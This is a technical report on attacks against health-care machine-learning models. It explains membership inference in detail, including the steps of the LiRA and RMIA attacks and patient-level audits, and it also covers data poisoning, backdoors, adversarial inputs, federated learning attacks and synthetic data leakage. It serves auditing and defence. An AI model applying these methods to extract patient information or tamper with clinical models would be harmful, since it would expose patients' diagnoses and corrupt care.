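# Security threats specific to AI in health care: model inversion, data poisoning, adversarial inputs, federated learning attacks and synthetic data leakage

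## What health IT security protects and what a trained model adds

Clinical AI models estimate something about a patient, such as whether a chest radiograph shows pneumonia or how likely someone on a ward is to develop sepsis. Developers compute a model's rules from training data, which in health care means patient records, images or text, rather than writing them by hand. An attacker may therefore be able to reach patient data or affect patient care without access to the computers that store the records. An attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers may be able to work out whose records were used to train it. Slipping a few records into the training data may also let an attacker make the model err later, on cases of their choosing.

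Five families of attack concern health care most. Model inversion uses a model to infer or reconstruct unknown features of a person's data. Membership inference, a closely related attack, determines whether a given person's record was in the training data. Data poisoning adds or changes training data so that the resulting model makes the errors the attacker wants. Adversarial inputs contain a small, deliberate change that alters the model's output. In federated learning, several institutions train one model by sharing parameter updates while each keeps its own records, which gives a dishonest partner additional ways to attack. Synthetic data, which are artificial records drawn from a generative model fitted to real ones, can leak details about the real patients outside the institution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a taxonomy that classifies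 attacks on machine learning by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

Ordinary hospital security exists largely to catch stolen passwords and copied files, and none of the five threats in this report requires either.

### What conventional security guards

In the United States, the Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, governs the security of electronic health data. It applies to health plans, clearinghouses, providers who bill electronically, and the companies that handle records for them, known in the law as business associates. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* sets out the rule's three aims. Confidentiality means that no unauthorised person or process obtains the data, integrity means that nobody alters or destroys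 it without authority, and availability means that an authorised person can access it on demand.

Five technical safeguards serve these aims, and each responds to a particular kind of event. Access control blocks requests from people and programs that don't have rights to the records. Audit controls record and examine activity in the system, so a reviewer who reads the logs can spot a clerk who opened three hundred charts on a ward where she does not work. The integrity standard covers unauthorised changes to data, such as an altered laboratory value. Authentication checks that people are who they claim to be, which guards against the use of borrowed badges and guessed passwords. Transmission security protects data from interception and tampering while it travels over a network.

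Some of the detailed measures under these headings are "required" and others, including encryption, are "addressable". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* that an organisation must adopt an addressable measure where it is reasonable and appropriate, and otherwise must document why it is not and use a reasonable alternative if one exists. The rule dates from 2003 and names no particular technology. HHS proposed an extensive revision in 2025 but has not finished it. The department's own forecast for the revision is July 2027, according to National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI* (2026).

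Nearly all the safeguards in that list depend on whether an action is authorised. In an invented example, a radiologist's account sends 4,000 images to a pneumonia model overnight and stores the scores. The account has the right to use the model, the password is correct, the connection is encrypted and no record has changed, so four of the five safeguards detect no problem. The audit log might reveal the activity, but only if the hospital logs queries to the model as well as to the database, and whoever reads the log recognises that 4,000 is an unusual number.

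A hospital can have a legal duty to look for leaks that these monitoring instruments cannot detect. The rule requires an accurate and thorough analysis of risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information, and makes no exception for risks that arise through a model. HHS gives the adoption of new technology as a reason to re-evaluate security. The definition of a breach in eCFR's *Definitions* depends on whether the privacy rules permitted an acquisition, use or disclosure of the information, and does not mention a break-in.

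### How training works

A very small model is enough to show the mechanism. The numbers here are invented. The model estimates the risk of sepsis from one blood measurement, x, and it has a single parameter, w, which is a number that training will adjust. From these it computes a confidence score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

Suppose w starts at 0.5, and the first training patient has x = 2 and developed sepsis. The model gives p = 0.73. The loss measures how wrong that prediction was. For a patient who developed sepsis, a common loss is −ln p, which is 0 when p = 1 and 0.31 here.

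The training program then computes the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the parameter changes. For this model it equals (p − y) × x, where y is 1 for a patient who had sepsis and 0 for one who did not. That gives (0.73 − 1) × 2, or about −0.54. The minus sign means that a larger w would lower the loss, so the program raises w by a small fraction of the gradient's size, say a tenth, to 0.554. Training on this patient's record has made the model slightly more confident about the same patient, with p now at 0.75 and the loss at 0.29.

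Training repeats the step over all the patients, usually many times. A model that reads radiographs is trained the same way, but has millions of parameters. The patient's measurement, x, is a factor in the gradient, so every adjustment to the model is calculated from patient records.

Developers hold back some records as a test set to measure how the model performs on patients who were not in its training data. If the average loss is 0.05 on the training set and 0.40 on the test set, the model has overfitted, meaning it has fitted peculiarities of the training patients that do not hold for patients in general. Overfitting is an accuracy problem for clinicians, and it also gives attackers a signal, because the model behaves differently on people in its training data than on everyone else. A model's retention of particular training records is called memorisation.

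### Why the model is a derived copy

The finished parameters are a function of the training records. Take one patient out, train again under the same conditions, and the parameters will generally come out a little different. In that sense the model is a copy of its data, though a lossy one, and how much of any one person survives in it varies enormously. The mean age of 10,000 patients says next to nothing about any of them. The mean age of three patients gives away the third exactly to anyone who knows the other two. A model with millions of parameters, fitted to a few thousand scans, can sit uncomfortably close to the second case, and one cannot tell by looking at the file. (Differential privacy, a guarantee that one record can change the probability of any output only by a limited amount, is an attempt to bound this in advance.)

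Database access controls do not protect the patient information that a trained model retains in its parameters. The training program reads the records once, under an authorized account, and the log shows an approved bulk read. The parameters are then saved in a file that goes wherever the product goes, whether to a cloud host, a vendor or a scanner in another city. People who query the model send no request to the database, so revoking their database rights does not change what the model can reveal. Deleting a patient's record does not change it either, because the parameters computed from that record stay the same.

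Influence also runs from records to model, and the two directions interact. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) is a survey organised around this loop. It cites work in which poisoning the training data made a model markedly more vulnerable to membership inference, so an attack on the model's integrity aided an attack on patients' confidentiality. One attack can also hinder another. In a second study cited in the survey, planting a backdoor (a learned fault that appears only when an input carries a chosen feature) made the model harder to steal afterwards. Privacy test results obtained with clean training data may therefore not hold once someone has tampered with that data.

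### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker's options depend mostly on which parts of the system they can access. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) grades access from the whole pipeline (training data, algorithm, settings and model) down to queries that return only a decision. Five attacker positions matter in health care.

A user of a prediction interface has black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot inspect the model. If the interface returns a score, an attacker can see, for example, that one patient's scan gets 0.98 and a similar one gets 0.81. If it returns only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", the attacker can't see that difference and has to estimate it indirectly with many more queries. Clinicians usually have black-box access, according to Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *SoK*, a survey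 of security research on health-care AI. Patients generally have no access to the system, but with telemedicine they may supply the data it analyzes. *SoK* suggests that a patient might want a false negative to escape the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list.

Anyone who holds a model's weights, or parameters, has white-box access. They can compute gradients and run as many queries as they like on their own machine, where the hospital keeps no log. A cloud provider may have this access, as may anyone who downloads a published model. Security researchers commonly model the provider as "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the service correctly but looks at whatever it handles. The meaning of "white-box" varies, so readers of test reports need to check which one is used. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) calls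 an attack white-box if the adversary has some information about the model or its training data, a much weaker condition than holding the parameters.

Someone who contributes data can write to the training set. The 2016 paper distinguishes injection, which adds new records, from modification, which changes existing ones. Contributors also differ in whether they control the labels. For example, a patient may upload a photograph of a mole, but the dermatologist who annotates it decides which diagnosis is recorded with it.

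Partners in joint training are in an unusually strong position to attack a model because they can both inspect and change it. In each round, they receive the shared model and send back an update, and the other hospitals cannot see the records used to produce it.

The recipient of a synthetic dataset may have no access to any model, but they can study the file for as long as they like and use any outside knowledge they have.

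Real attackers combine positions. According to Chang and colleagues, insurers may have the strongest financial incentive to manipulate clinical AI but very little access, so they would need a partner who has some. The survey also mentions a US prosecution of 193 defendants, including 76 doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over health-care fraud with $1.6 billion in actual losses. The case is good evidence of motive among people with legitimate accounts, but the survey does not connect it with an attack on a model, so it does not show how they would carry one out.

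Published attacks often assume the attacker has more than this. Chang and colleagues report that privacy research commonly assumes the attacker knows the model's architecture and owns a second dataset drawn from the same distribution as the training data. A rival hospital might meet both conditions, but a curious neighbour would not. Reported attack successes and failures therefore mean little unless one knows what knowledge and data the tester assumed the attacker had.

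The research is also lopsided. Of the studies in the survey, 43.8% concern adversarial inputs and 41.1% concern diagnosis from images, while only about 2% concern disease-risk prediction. The lack of a published attack on a sepsis-risk score is therefore mostly evidence that few people have tried one.

### Measuring whether an attack works

Many of these attacks come down to a yes-or-no question with a score attached, just as a diagnostic test does, and the same measures apply. Take ten people, five of whom were in the training data and five of whom were not. An attacker gives each a score for how likely they are to have been in it. The scores are invented:

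- in the training data: 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40
- not in it: 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20

The attacker picks a threshold and labels every record that scores above it a member. A higher threshold mislabels fewer non-members but misses more members. At 0.65, three of the five members score above the threshold, a true-positive rate of 60%, and so does one of the five non-members, a false-positive rate of 20%. At 0.78 the rates are 40% and 0%, and at 0.45 they are 80% and 60%.

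The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here the member has the higher score in 19 of the 25 possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 19/25, or 0.76.

The AUC does not show how often an attack is right when it identifies someone as a member of the training data. Suppose 1,000 patients were in the training data and the attacker has a list of 100,000 candidates that includes them. An attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20% would flag 600 members and 19,800 non-members, so only about 3% of the people it flagged would be members. Another attack might find only 5% of the members but wrongly flag just one non-member in 10,000, giving 50 correct identifications and about 10 wrong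 ones. Its AUC could be close to 0.5 and it would miss most patients, but it would still expose 50 of them. Any privacy test should therefore report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate alongside the AUC.

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that a diagnostic model's clinical usefulness depends on its operating threshold, how common the disease is and the consequences of each kind of error, and that high accuracy on past data does not establish that a model is useful. An attack could make a cancer model miss more tumours and raise fewer false alarms without changing its overall accuracy.

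Attacks that aim to cause errors need other measures. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) uses three for adversarial inputs: the attack success rate, the size of the perturbation, and the gap between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack. A success rate is almost meaningless without the perturbation size, because painting over an image can also fool a model. The paper illustrates the danger with altered radiographs that hide a malignancy, but its experiments used everyday photographs and handwritten digits, so its results can't be used to estimate how often the attack would work in a radiology department.

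The table sets the five threats side by side. The log column assumes that the attacker already holds the position legitimately.

| Threat | Position needed | What is harmed | What a conventional log would show | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion and membership inference | User of a prediction interface; stronger for a holder of the weights | Confidentiality of the training data | Valid queries from a valid account, perhaps very many; nothing if the attacker has the weights | AUC and true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate; for reconstructions, closeness to the real record |
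| Data poisoning | Contributor of data, or anyone who can write to the training set | Integrity of the model | Routine entries, uploads or annotations | Share of targeted cases that go wrong while accuracy on other cases holds up |
| Adversarial inputs | Anyone who supplies or can alter an input | Integrity of a single output | A normal image followed by a normal prediction | Attack success rate at a stated perturbation size |
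| Federated learning attacks | Partner in joint training, or the operator of the central server | Confidentiality of the partners' records, or integrity of the shared model | Scheduled updates over an encrypted connection | Closeness of reconstructed records; success rate of a planted fault |
| Synthetic data leakage | Recipient of the dataset | Confidentiality of the real records behind it | An approved release, then nothing | Membership-inference rates; accuracy in guessing a hidden attribute |

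### How much of this is new

Some people in health-care security doubt that AI has changed the nature of the problem. Chris Newton-Smith, chief executive of the compliance-software company IO, makes this argument in *Infosecurity Europe*, Infosecurity Magazine's report on a June 2026 trade conference. He says AI changes the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks but amplifies existing weaknesses rather than creating new risks. He advises strengthening governance, staff capability, supplier assurance and risk management first.

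He sells compliance software, and he was talking mainly about AI as a tool for attackers and defenders, not about attacks on clinical models. Still, the same report offers some support for his view. It cites research by the security company Proofpoint which found that 93% of health-care organisations suffered at least one cyber-attack in 2025, with an average of 43 each. A speaker at the conference also described medical devices that stay in service for 15 to 20 years on outdated operating systems. A criminal who wants patient records in bulk will surely find it easier to break into an unpatched server than to use membership inference. Chang and colleagues, who take attacks on models very seriously, also expect cybercriminals to break in through legacy Windows machines and the archive servers that store a hospital's scans. From there, they could poison training data as easily as encrypt it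 for ransom.

NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) similarly assumes that an organisation has already put in place the moderate baseline from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adds measures specific to AI. NIST had received feedback "not to reinvent the wheel".

The amplification view seems right about the way many attackers would get into position, and several older controls block that step. But the view seems wrong about what attackers can do after that.

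Identifying users comes before the other safeguards. If every query to a model requires a named account, a hospital can count each person's queries and cut off anyone who sends 4,000 in a night. It can't do this when a whole ward shares one login. The Security Rule already requires a unique identifier for each user.

Least privilege means giving each account only the rights its work needs. It applies to three things that hospitals may not think of as patient data: the file of weights, the folder of training data, and the detail in the model's output. Few people need to download the weights, and the person who annotates images does not need the right to start a training run. An interface that returns a decision without a score gives a black-box attacker less information, but it also withholds the score from clinicians who find it useful.

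A hospital's supplier checks cover the vendor that hosts the model. As a business associate, the vendor must report security incidents and bind its own subcontractors to the rule. The hospital need not obtain assurances directly from those subcontractors, so if one of them holds the model's weights, the hospital learns through the vendor how they are protected. A pre-trained model downloaded from a public repository comes with no such contract.

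Backups matter most for poisoning. The rule requires retrievable exact copies of health information, but it does not mention a model's weights or the exact records used to train it. A hospital needs dated copies of both so that it can go back to a version from before the tampering and compare, because the latest copy will contain the tampering too. Checksums, which reveal any change to a file, can expose an alteration made after somebody approved the dataset, but not a bad record that was in it from the start.

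These controls do much less against an attacker who has legitimate access. The federated partner signed an agreement, the recipient of the synthetic data filled in a request form, and the clinician needs access to work. The hospital cannot lock them out without defeating the purpose of letting them in, so it has to test how much they could extract from the model or the dataset.

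## Testing whether a model reveals whose data trained it

Membership inference, the most basic of these tests, checks whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The idea comes from genomics. As Hu, Salcic and colleagues recount in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), Homer and colleagues showed that published summary statistics about a set of genomes could reveal whether a particular genome was in the set. Shokri and colleagues later identified records in neural networks' training data using only the scores the networks returned.

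### When membership gives away a diagnosis

The harm from revealing that a person's data trained a model depends on who else was in the training data. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in that model's training data had cancer, so anyone who can establish that a person's blood test was included learns the diagnosis, which a routine blood test does not show.

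Moritz Knolle, the study's first author, describes a hypothetical consequence in the Technical University of Munich's article *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). A patient who let researchers use their data recovers from cancer and years later applies for private supplementary insurance. The insurer has learned through a third party that the applicant's record helped train a tumour model, and it charges more without explaining why.

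Ben Glocker, one of Knolle's co-authors, points out in an Imperial College London article by Ntumba that knowing a person's data was used to train a model may reveal little if the model was trained on a broad population, but can directly reveal sensitive information if it was built from data on one disease or from one hospital.

Many clinical datasets fall between these extremes, and comparing the disease rate in the dataset with the rate in the population shows where. Suppose 1% of people of a certain age have a disease (the figures are invented). If a developer trains on everyone who came through the clinic, about 1% of the patients in the data have the disease, so an attacker who learns that someone was in the data still estimates a 1% chance that the person has it. If the developer instead recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, that estimate rises to 50%. A tester can make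 this comparison from the dataset's description before running any attack. If an attacker would learn nothing from membership, a high attack score matters much less.

### How a likelihood-ratio attack decides

Models tend to be more confident about their training records, but labelling every high-confidence record a member of the training data is an unreliable attack, because models are also confident about easy records they were not trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a model that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attack was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of photographs on which the model had the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time.

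A likelihood-ratio attack corrects for this by working out what confidence to expect for each record. The version by Carlini and colleagues, which they call LiRA, has four steps:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data and trains many *reference models* on random subsets, so that half of the models have the record in question in their training data and half do not.
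2. The attacker asks each reference model how confident it is in the record's correct label. This confidence, p, becomes a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas their logits follow something close to a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the logits from the models trained with the record and another to those from the models trained without it. Each curve needs only a mean and a standard deviation.
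4. The attacker queries the target model with the record, reads off the height of both curves at the resulting logit, and divides the "with" height by the "without" height. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member.

LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test finds more members at whatever false-positive rate the attacker will accept. LiRA only approximates the ideal ratio test, because it uses a single confidence value and relies on the assumption of bell-curve distributions.

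Two invented patients, Anna and David, illustrate the correction. For each patient's scan, the logits have a standard deviation of 0.8 across models trained with the scan and 0.6 across models trained without it. Anna's scan is unusual, so the mean logit is 3.0 (a confidence of about 0.95) for models trained with it and 1.0 (about 0.73) for models trained without it. David's scan looks like hundreds of others, so his means are 2.1 (about 0.89) and 2.0 (about 0.88).

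The target model now returns a confidence of 0.95 for both Anna's and David's scans. That result is about 140 times as likely if Anna's scan was in the training data as if it was not, but the ratio for David's scan is only about 1.5, which is very weak evidence that his was included. An attacker who looked only at the confidence would miss this difference.

### A hundred reference models or one

LiRA takes a lot of computing time. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models for most of their experiments. At about six minutes per model for CIFAR-10, this would take a single processor more than a day. A developer testing its own model can train one set of reference models on random halves of the dataset and use them to test every record in it. An outsider who wants to test a new person's record has to train again with that record.

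Carlini and colleagues also offer an offline version of LiRA that uses only models trained without the record, and report that it found at most 20% fewer members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023), Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri ran the published code and could not reproduce this. With 127 reference models on CIFAR-10, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.55, against 0.72 for the full attack with 254. If offline LiRA finds few members, that is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

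Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their own attack, RMIA, to work with only one or two reference models. It compensates for having so few by comparing the record with other people's records. Suppose the target model gives a scan a confidence of 0.95 and a reference model trained without the scan gives 0.73. RMIA adjusts the reference figure upwards, to, say, 0.80, because models trained with the scan would have given a higher figure. The ratio 0.95/0.80 is 1.19. The attacker then computes the same ratio for several hundred other patients' scans. If the first scan's ratio is higher than 99% of the others, the target model is more confident about it than the scan's easiness would explain, and the attacker classifies it as part of the training data. In the attack's simplest setting, this 99% cut-off gives a false-positive rate of about 1%.

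With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69, while LiRA reached 0.53. Using 127 reference models raised RMIA's AUC only to 0.72, but it raised the share of members RMIA found with no false positives from 0.5% to 3.1%. A tester who uses few reference models can therefore get the attack's average performance about right and still miss most of the patients whom an attacker could identify with confidence.

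Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is the stronger attack when the tester can train many reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that RMIA with 254 reference models found up to about 50% more members than LiRA at zero false positives, although LiRA had a slightly higher AUC on one of three datasets. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, did not run RMIA themselves, but they cite later comparisons in which LiRA found a substantially larger number of vulnerable records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They conclude that newer methods do not beat LiRA once an attacker has more than 128 reference models. Both findings could be true because the comparisons use different false-positive rates, and a tester who has already trained the reference models can run both attacks with little extra computation.

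### One patient's risk

Because LiRA describes each record with two bell curves, the AUC for that record alone follows from a short formula:

AUC = Φ( (m_in − m_out) / √(s_in² + s_out²) )

Here m_in and s_in are the mean and standard deviation of the logits from models trained with the record, and m_out and s_out are the mean and standard deviation of the logits from models trained without it. Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The result is the probability that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it.

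With standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, the denominator is 1. Anna's AUC is Φ(3.0 − 1.0) = Φ(2), or 0.98. David's is Φ(2.1 − 2.0) = Φ(0.1), or 0.54.

If Anna is in a dataset with 99 people like David, the average of the 100 scores is 0.544, compared with 0.540 without her. A report that gives only the average would make the model look barely better than guessing, which is correct for the other 99 people but hides Anna's much higher score.

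For this reason, Carlini and colleagues judge attacks by the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. Knolle and colleagues think even this measure is too coarse, because it pools all the records and cannot show which patients are exposed.

### The patient-level audit

Knolle and colleagues applied the formula to seven medical datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 target models, each on a random half of the patients, so each record was in the training data of about 100 models. Most were small networks with around 1.5 million parameters, and most image models used pictures only 64 pixels across. The models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

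| Dataset | Records | Patients | What the models predict | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 224,313 chest X-rays | 64,539 | 14 chest findings | 0.892 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays | 65,379 | 14 chest findings | 0.851 |
| Fitzpatrick 17k | 16,523 skin images | Unknown | Benign, malignant or not a growth | 0.872 |
| FairVision | 28,542 retinal images | 28,542 | Three eye diseases and their stages | 0.817 |
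| EMBED | 360,159 mammograms | 19,429 | Breast density | 0.936 |
| PTB-XL | 21,799 electrocardiograms | 18,869 | Common heart conditions | 0.916 |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | 418,007 emergency visits | 201,213 | Admission to hospital | 0.815 |

Patients often have several records, and recognising any one of them as training data is enough to reveal that the patient's data was used. Knolle and colleagues therefore took the highest score among a patient's records as the patient's score. They also kept all of a patient's records together when dividing the data. In early trials they had divided the data record by record, which made patients with several similar scans look safer than they were, presumably because models trained without a given scan had often been trained on a near-copy of it.

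In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly vulnerable, while the pooled attack did little better than guessing. Training included explicit steps against overfitting, so carelessness does not explain the result.

The size of that small group varied greatly with the model. On Fitzpatrick 17k, no image had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. With a larger network of the same type, the share was 1 in 10,000, or one or two images. With a vision transformer, a much bigger design that others had first trained on 14 million ordinary photographs, the share rose to 1 in 1,000 and finally to 1 in 10. Diagnostic performance also improved, so a developer would have had good reason to choose the riskiest model.

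Knolle and colleagues attribute the rise to model capacity. That is probably right for the first steps, and they saw a similar though weaker trend on CheXpert. The last and largest step, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, is harder to interpret, because the transformer's design stayed the same while the images grew from 64 to 128 pixels across. Finer detail gives a model more to memorise about each image. If that explains the jump, tests on shrunken images may understate the risk of products that process full-size scans. The audit may also overstate the risk, because its models were trained on only half the data and attacks may weaken as training sets grow.

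Taking the highest of several scores can inflate the results for patients with many scans, because each scan is another opportunity for a high score to arise by chance. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) measured this effect by repeating a similar audit on chest X-rays with the membership labels shuffled at random. The top 1% of patients still scored about 0.61 or more. A patient score of 0.60 is therefore no evidence of exposure, while 0.95 is far above what chance produces. The number of images per patient explained 19% to 33% of the variation in patients' scores when the paper used the maximum, but 4% or less in most models when it used the mean or a single random record. The maximum suits an attacker who holds a patient's whole file and can choose the most revealing scan. It overstates the risk from an attacker with one scan, so an audit should report results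 for both kinds of attacker.

### Which patients are exposed

Knolle and colleagues next compared the most vulnerable 1% of records in each of four datasets with the whole dataset. Among emergency visits, records from Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, those from patients with a cancer diagnosis 18% more often, and those from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, 126% more often. In the mammography data, images with a finding suspicious for cancer appeared 1,179% more often than expected, and images of extremely dense breasts 755% more often. The mammography models had learned only to estimate breast density and never had access to the tumour findings.

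If a group is over-represented by 1,179%, its share of the highest-risk 1% of records is nearly 13 times its share of the dataset, so about 13% of its records are in that 1%. The same calculation gives roughly 2.3% for Medicaid patients and 1.3% for Black patients. The differences are real, but most members of each group are outside the highest-risk 1%.

The groups with the largest excess risk were mostly small, contributing less than a fifth of a dataset's records, though the correlation between small size and excess risk was weak to moderate. One theoretical reason to expect some connection is that a model can learn common cases from general patterns but may have to fit rare ones individually to do well on similar patients later. If so, patients with rare diseases, who have the most to gain from a better model, would also lose the most privacy.

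Askari and Golnari tested a possible remedy, which is to remove information about race, age and sex from what the model uses. They left three *encoders*, large pre-trained networks that turn an X-ray into a list of several hundred numbers, unchanged. On top of these they trained 200 small classifiers, called heads, in each configuration, using 15,000 patients from CheXpert and 15,000 from another public collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. For every patient, they measured how easily the patient's demographics could be read from the encoder's output and how easily an attacker could detect whether the patient was in the training data.

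How strongly a model encoded demographic information had almost nothing to do with how much it leaked. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation was at most 0.035 in size, and the test used was designed to establish that an effect is negligible, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. In the NIH data, a modest link appeared for age in the longest-trained heads, but stronger encoding went with less leakage. Mathematically erasing the demographic information left the attack's AUC essentially unchanged, at 0.907 before and 0.913 after in the leakiest configuration. This evidence is weaker because the erasure was incomplete, and a more flexible test could still recover patients' sex almost perfectly. The erasure did make the models fairer. With one encoder, the gap in missed disease between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054.

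This result is compatible with the audit by Knolle and colleagues. They counted which groups appear among the most exposed records, whereas Askari and Golnari asked whether exposure follows from the model's representation of demographics. In the second study, exposure was predicted by having many findings, rare findings or few similar patients nearby in the encoder's output. People in small groups may well be atypical in these ways more often. But these features left most of the variation between patients unexplained, so a tester cannot identify the vulnerable patients by looking for unusual scans and has to measure their exposure.

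### From a score to an accusation

As the earlier example of 100,000 candidates showed, an attack can wrongly flag many people as members when few of the candidates were in the training data. Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members, an attack that finds 50% of members at that rate flags 50 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so only about a third of the people it flags are members.

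In general, if a share π of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are right, known as the precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people had been members, the same attack would have been right 85% of the time.

The formula also shows that Anna's likelihood ratio of 140 is not conclusive by itself. If the attacker initially saw a 1% chance that her data trained the model, odds of 1 to 99, the odds become 140 to 99, a probability of 59%. If the attacker started at 50%, the probability rises to more than 99%. TUM describes some patients as linkable to a model with "near‑100 percent certainty", but an AUC close to 1 justifies that only if the attacker already had good grounds for suspicion. The danger is greatest from someone who knows, for example, that a person attended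 the hospital in the right year.

Real attacks do worse than these calculations suggest, because the attacker has to set a threshold without access to the target's training data. Jebreel and Sánchez measured the difference on CIFAR-10 photographs. When they tuned the threshold on the target model's own records, as most published studies do, precision was perfect every time. When they instead set it from the reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and assumed that 1% of candidates were members, precision was 95% for a heavily overfitted model, 67% for one trained with ordinary measures against overfitting, and 49% for one that had also been pre-trained on other images. The last two figures varied greatly from model to model, and in those cases the attack found fewer than 1 in 400 members.

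The records that an audit flags also change from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez repeated the procedure 12 times, changing only the random starting point. The runs flagged 4,833 different photographs in total, but only 367 appeared in all 12. The ranking of photographs by vulnerability was more stable, and most that dropped out of the top 1% in a given run fell only slightly below it. A developer who deletes or protects the few hundred records that one audit flags will therefore miss others that are nearly as exposed. An audit is more useful as an estimate of how many patients are at risk, and what kind, than as a list of which ones.

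### What an outsider must already hold

Georg Kaissis, a senior author on the patient-level audit, says in TUM's article that an attacker needs access to the model, the record of the person in question, and reference models built from similar data. In Carlini and colleagues' version of the attack, the attacker also needs the record's correct label.

The most serious obstacle is that the attacker needs the target's record. Kaissis suggests that it might come from a cyberattack, but a thief with someone's full oncology file already knows about the cancer and gains almost nothing by learning that the file also trained a model. Membership inference is more useful when the record itself is innocuous but belonging to the training population is sensitive. The blood-test model fits this description, and an insurer or an employer's medical service might hold a person's blood test. The attacker would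 still not know the label, which is whether the treatment worked, but could try both possibilities, though this would produce more false alarms.

An attacker may not need the entire record. Knolle and colleagues tested attacks on emergency visits using 20 of 64 features, including age, sex, vital signs and the complaints that brought the patient in, and set the rest to zero. For electrocardiograms, they used one of the twelve leads. The attacks were generally weaker, but some patients still had high scores.

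Obtaining reference models is no longer much of a barrier. Knolle and colleagues attacked two published chest X-ray models, one trained on CheXpert from Stanford and the other on MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital. They used RMIA with a single downloaded reference model, trained on a third dataset called PadChest, so they didn't need to train a model or use specialised hardware. The attack's AUC was 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

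Those two figures need care because the members were 25,000 X-rays from one hospital and the non-members were 25,000 from the other. Each model was attacked in turn, so the results can't be explained by one hospital's images being easier. But a model may be more confident about all X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, including those of patients who were not in that data, and this would raise the AUC without any memorisation. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets differ and argue that a real attacker would face the same mixture. That is fair for an attacker who doesn't know where a patient was treated. The figures are probably too high for an attacker who does know and wants to find out whether that patient was in the dataset.

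Counting queries is unlikely to catch such an attack, because a likelihood-ratio attack needs only one query per person. RMIA also queries comparison records, but these can be any similar scans, so the queries would look like part of a clinician's normal workload.

### What reduces the leak

Ordinary good training practice makes it considerably harder to detect whose data trained a model. Jebreel and Sánchez compared a standard CIFAR-10 model with one that had stronger measures against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images and switching off some units during training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and the model's accuracy rose slightly. Starting from a network pre-trained on other images lowered the true-positive rate to 0.5% and raised accuracy further.

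Askari and Golnari found comparable reductions in leakage with medical images. Using an encoder specialised in radiology, they trained a head with a hidden layer for 30 passes through the CheXpert data. The pooled attack reached an AUC of 0.907, and 59.6% of patients had individual scores of 0.9 or more. With a simpler, linear head, the AUC was 0.694 and the share of patients was 1.4%, while diagnostic performance was practically the same. Training the hidden-layer head for only five passes worked about as well. However, with another encoder on the NIH data, shorter training lowered diagnostic AUC by about 0.02.

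Pre-training does not guarantee protection, however. The transformer that exposed 1 in 10 skin images in the audit by Knolle and colleagues had been pre-trained on ordinary photographs, and all the configurations in Askari and Golnari's study used pre-trained encoders. Federated learning does not help against this attack, which works on the finished model regardless of where the records were during training. When being in the training data would itself reveal something about a person, Knolle and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who may query the model or training it with differential privacy, which lowered the risk in their experiments.

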